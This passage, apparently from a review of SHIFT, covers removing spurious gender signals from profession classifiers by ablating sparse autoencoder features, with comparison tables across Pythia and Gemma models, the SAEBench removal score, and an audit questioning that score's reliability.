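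Deciding which features to remove therefore depends on knowing the task, and people may disagree about the choice. A feature for maternity wards, for instance, might carry information about both nursing and gender. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that feature labels may vary with the annotator and the task.

### Larger models and simpler methods

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Gemma-2 9B. They also tested a simpler method, CircuitLasso. For this task, it trains a sparse linear classifier directly on the SAE features of a single layer, averaged over tokens. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. The table gives profession accuracy, with the worst group in parentheses:

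| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 (24.4) | 69.6 (4.1) | 70.8 (23.4) |
| SHIFT | 88.5 (76.0) | 72.8 (43.7) | 77.1 (67.9) |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 (89.0) | 94.2 (92.4) | 96.0 (90.3) |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 (67.7) | 90.1 (86.8) | 94.7 (91.5) |
| Sparse probe on SAE features | 84.0 (70.0) | 90.5 (87.5) | 95.0 (91.0) |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 (88.7) | 95.1 (92.9) | 96.9 (91.5) |
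| Oracle | 93.0 (91.4) | 95.1 (91.7) | 95.7 (90.5) |

SHIFT still works on the largest model, but its advantage over the 20 keywords shrinks as models grow. With retraining, it leads on profession by 9.8 points on Pythia, 4.1 on the smaller Gemma and 1.3 on the larger one. On the worst group, it leads by 21.3 points on Pythia but trails by 1.2 on the larger Gemma. Several methods match or beat the oracle on the larger Gemma, so the task can hardly distinguish between them any more.

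The sparse probe's success is surprising, because there is no obvious reason why training on male professors and female nurses would make a probe rely more on profession features than on gender features.

CircuitLasso's results suggest that the circuit contributes little here. A list of features from one layer, with no edges and no tracing through the model, does as well as SHIFT once both are retrained. The benefit seems to come from having readable features and a person to sort them. Yin and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy in less computing time. On Gemma-2 9B, their method took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, both without retraining. Neither figure includes the time a person spends reading through roughly 60 or 70 features, which probably matters more.

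### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of dictionaries called Spurious Correlation Removal. In place of a human judge, they train a probe to predict the spurious signal and remove the features that contribute most to it, usually 20. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

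where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after ablation, the biased classifier and the oracle. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' results without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

The benchmark covers more than one bias, using four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the spurious signal is whether the review is positive. But it needs labels for the spurious signal, which SHIFT was designed not to need. It therefore tests whether a dictionary separates two concepts, but not whether a person would notice the unwanted one.

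Karvonen and colleagues scored seven SAE designs on Gemma-2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, did best at typical levels of sparsity. Most other designs did worse with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the cause is feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides a concept among more features. If a concept is divided among 50 features, removing 20 leaves more of it behind. Matryoshka SAEs didn't show the same advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

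These rankings are now doubtful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark, which he had helped create, and advises against using this score. For two of four SAEs, the score fell during training, even with only 10 features removed. Chanin also tested 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features, along with a perfect dictionary built from those features. With 10 features removed, 11 of the SAEs outscored the perfect dictionary. The correlation between the score and how well an SAE had recovered the true features was +0.65 with 10 features removed, −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500.

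Removing a fixed number of features may be part of the problem. If a perfect dictionary represents the spurious concept with one feature, removing 500 also deletes 499 others, some of which the classifier may need. A human judge could stop after removing the one feature that represents the concept.

Researchers still use the score. *Aligned Training* (2026), from the same month as the audit, uses it to compare training methods. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), from three months later, describes a score of 1 as perfect removal of all spurious bias. Chanin's findings don't affect SHIFT's own results, which are accuracies on labeled biographies and don't rank dictionaries.

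### An easy bias to recognize

Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, and even a 9-billion-parameter model is small. The bias is also unusually easy to find, because English marks gender with a few common pronouns and first names. Neither study includes the obvious baseline of deleting those words from the biographies before training.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove signals that nobody knew about in advance, but the people judging the features had built gender into the training set themselves. A subtler signal, such as the writing style of one hospital's website, might be spread over features that no one would recognize as irrelevant, or lie in the SAE's reconstruction errors, which SHIFT leaves in place. The choice of layer also favored a large improvement on Gemma. Many layers did equally well on the training distribution, so the researchers used the balanced data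 to pick the one where the original classifier generalized worst.

In a stricter test, one team would plant a spurious signal, and another team would decide which features to remove without being told what the signal is.
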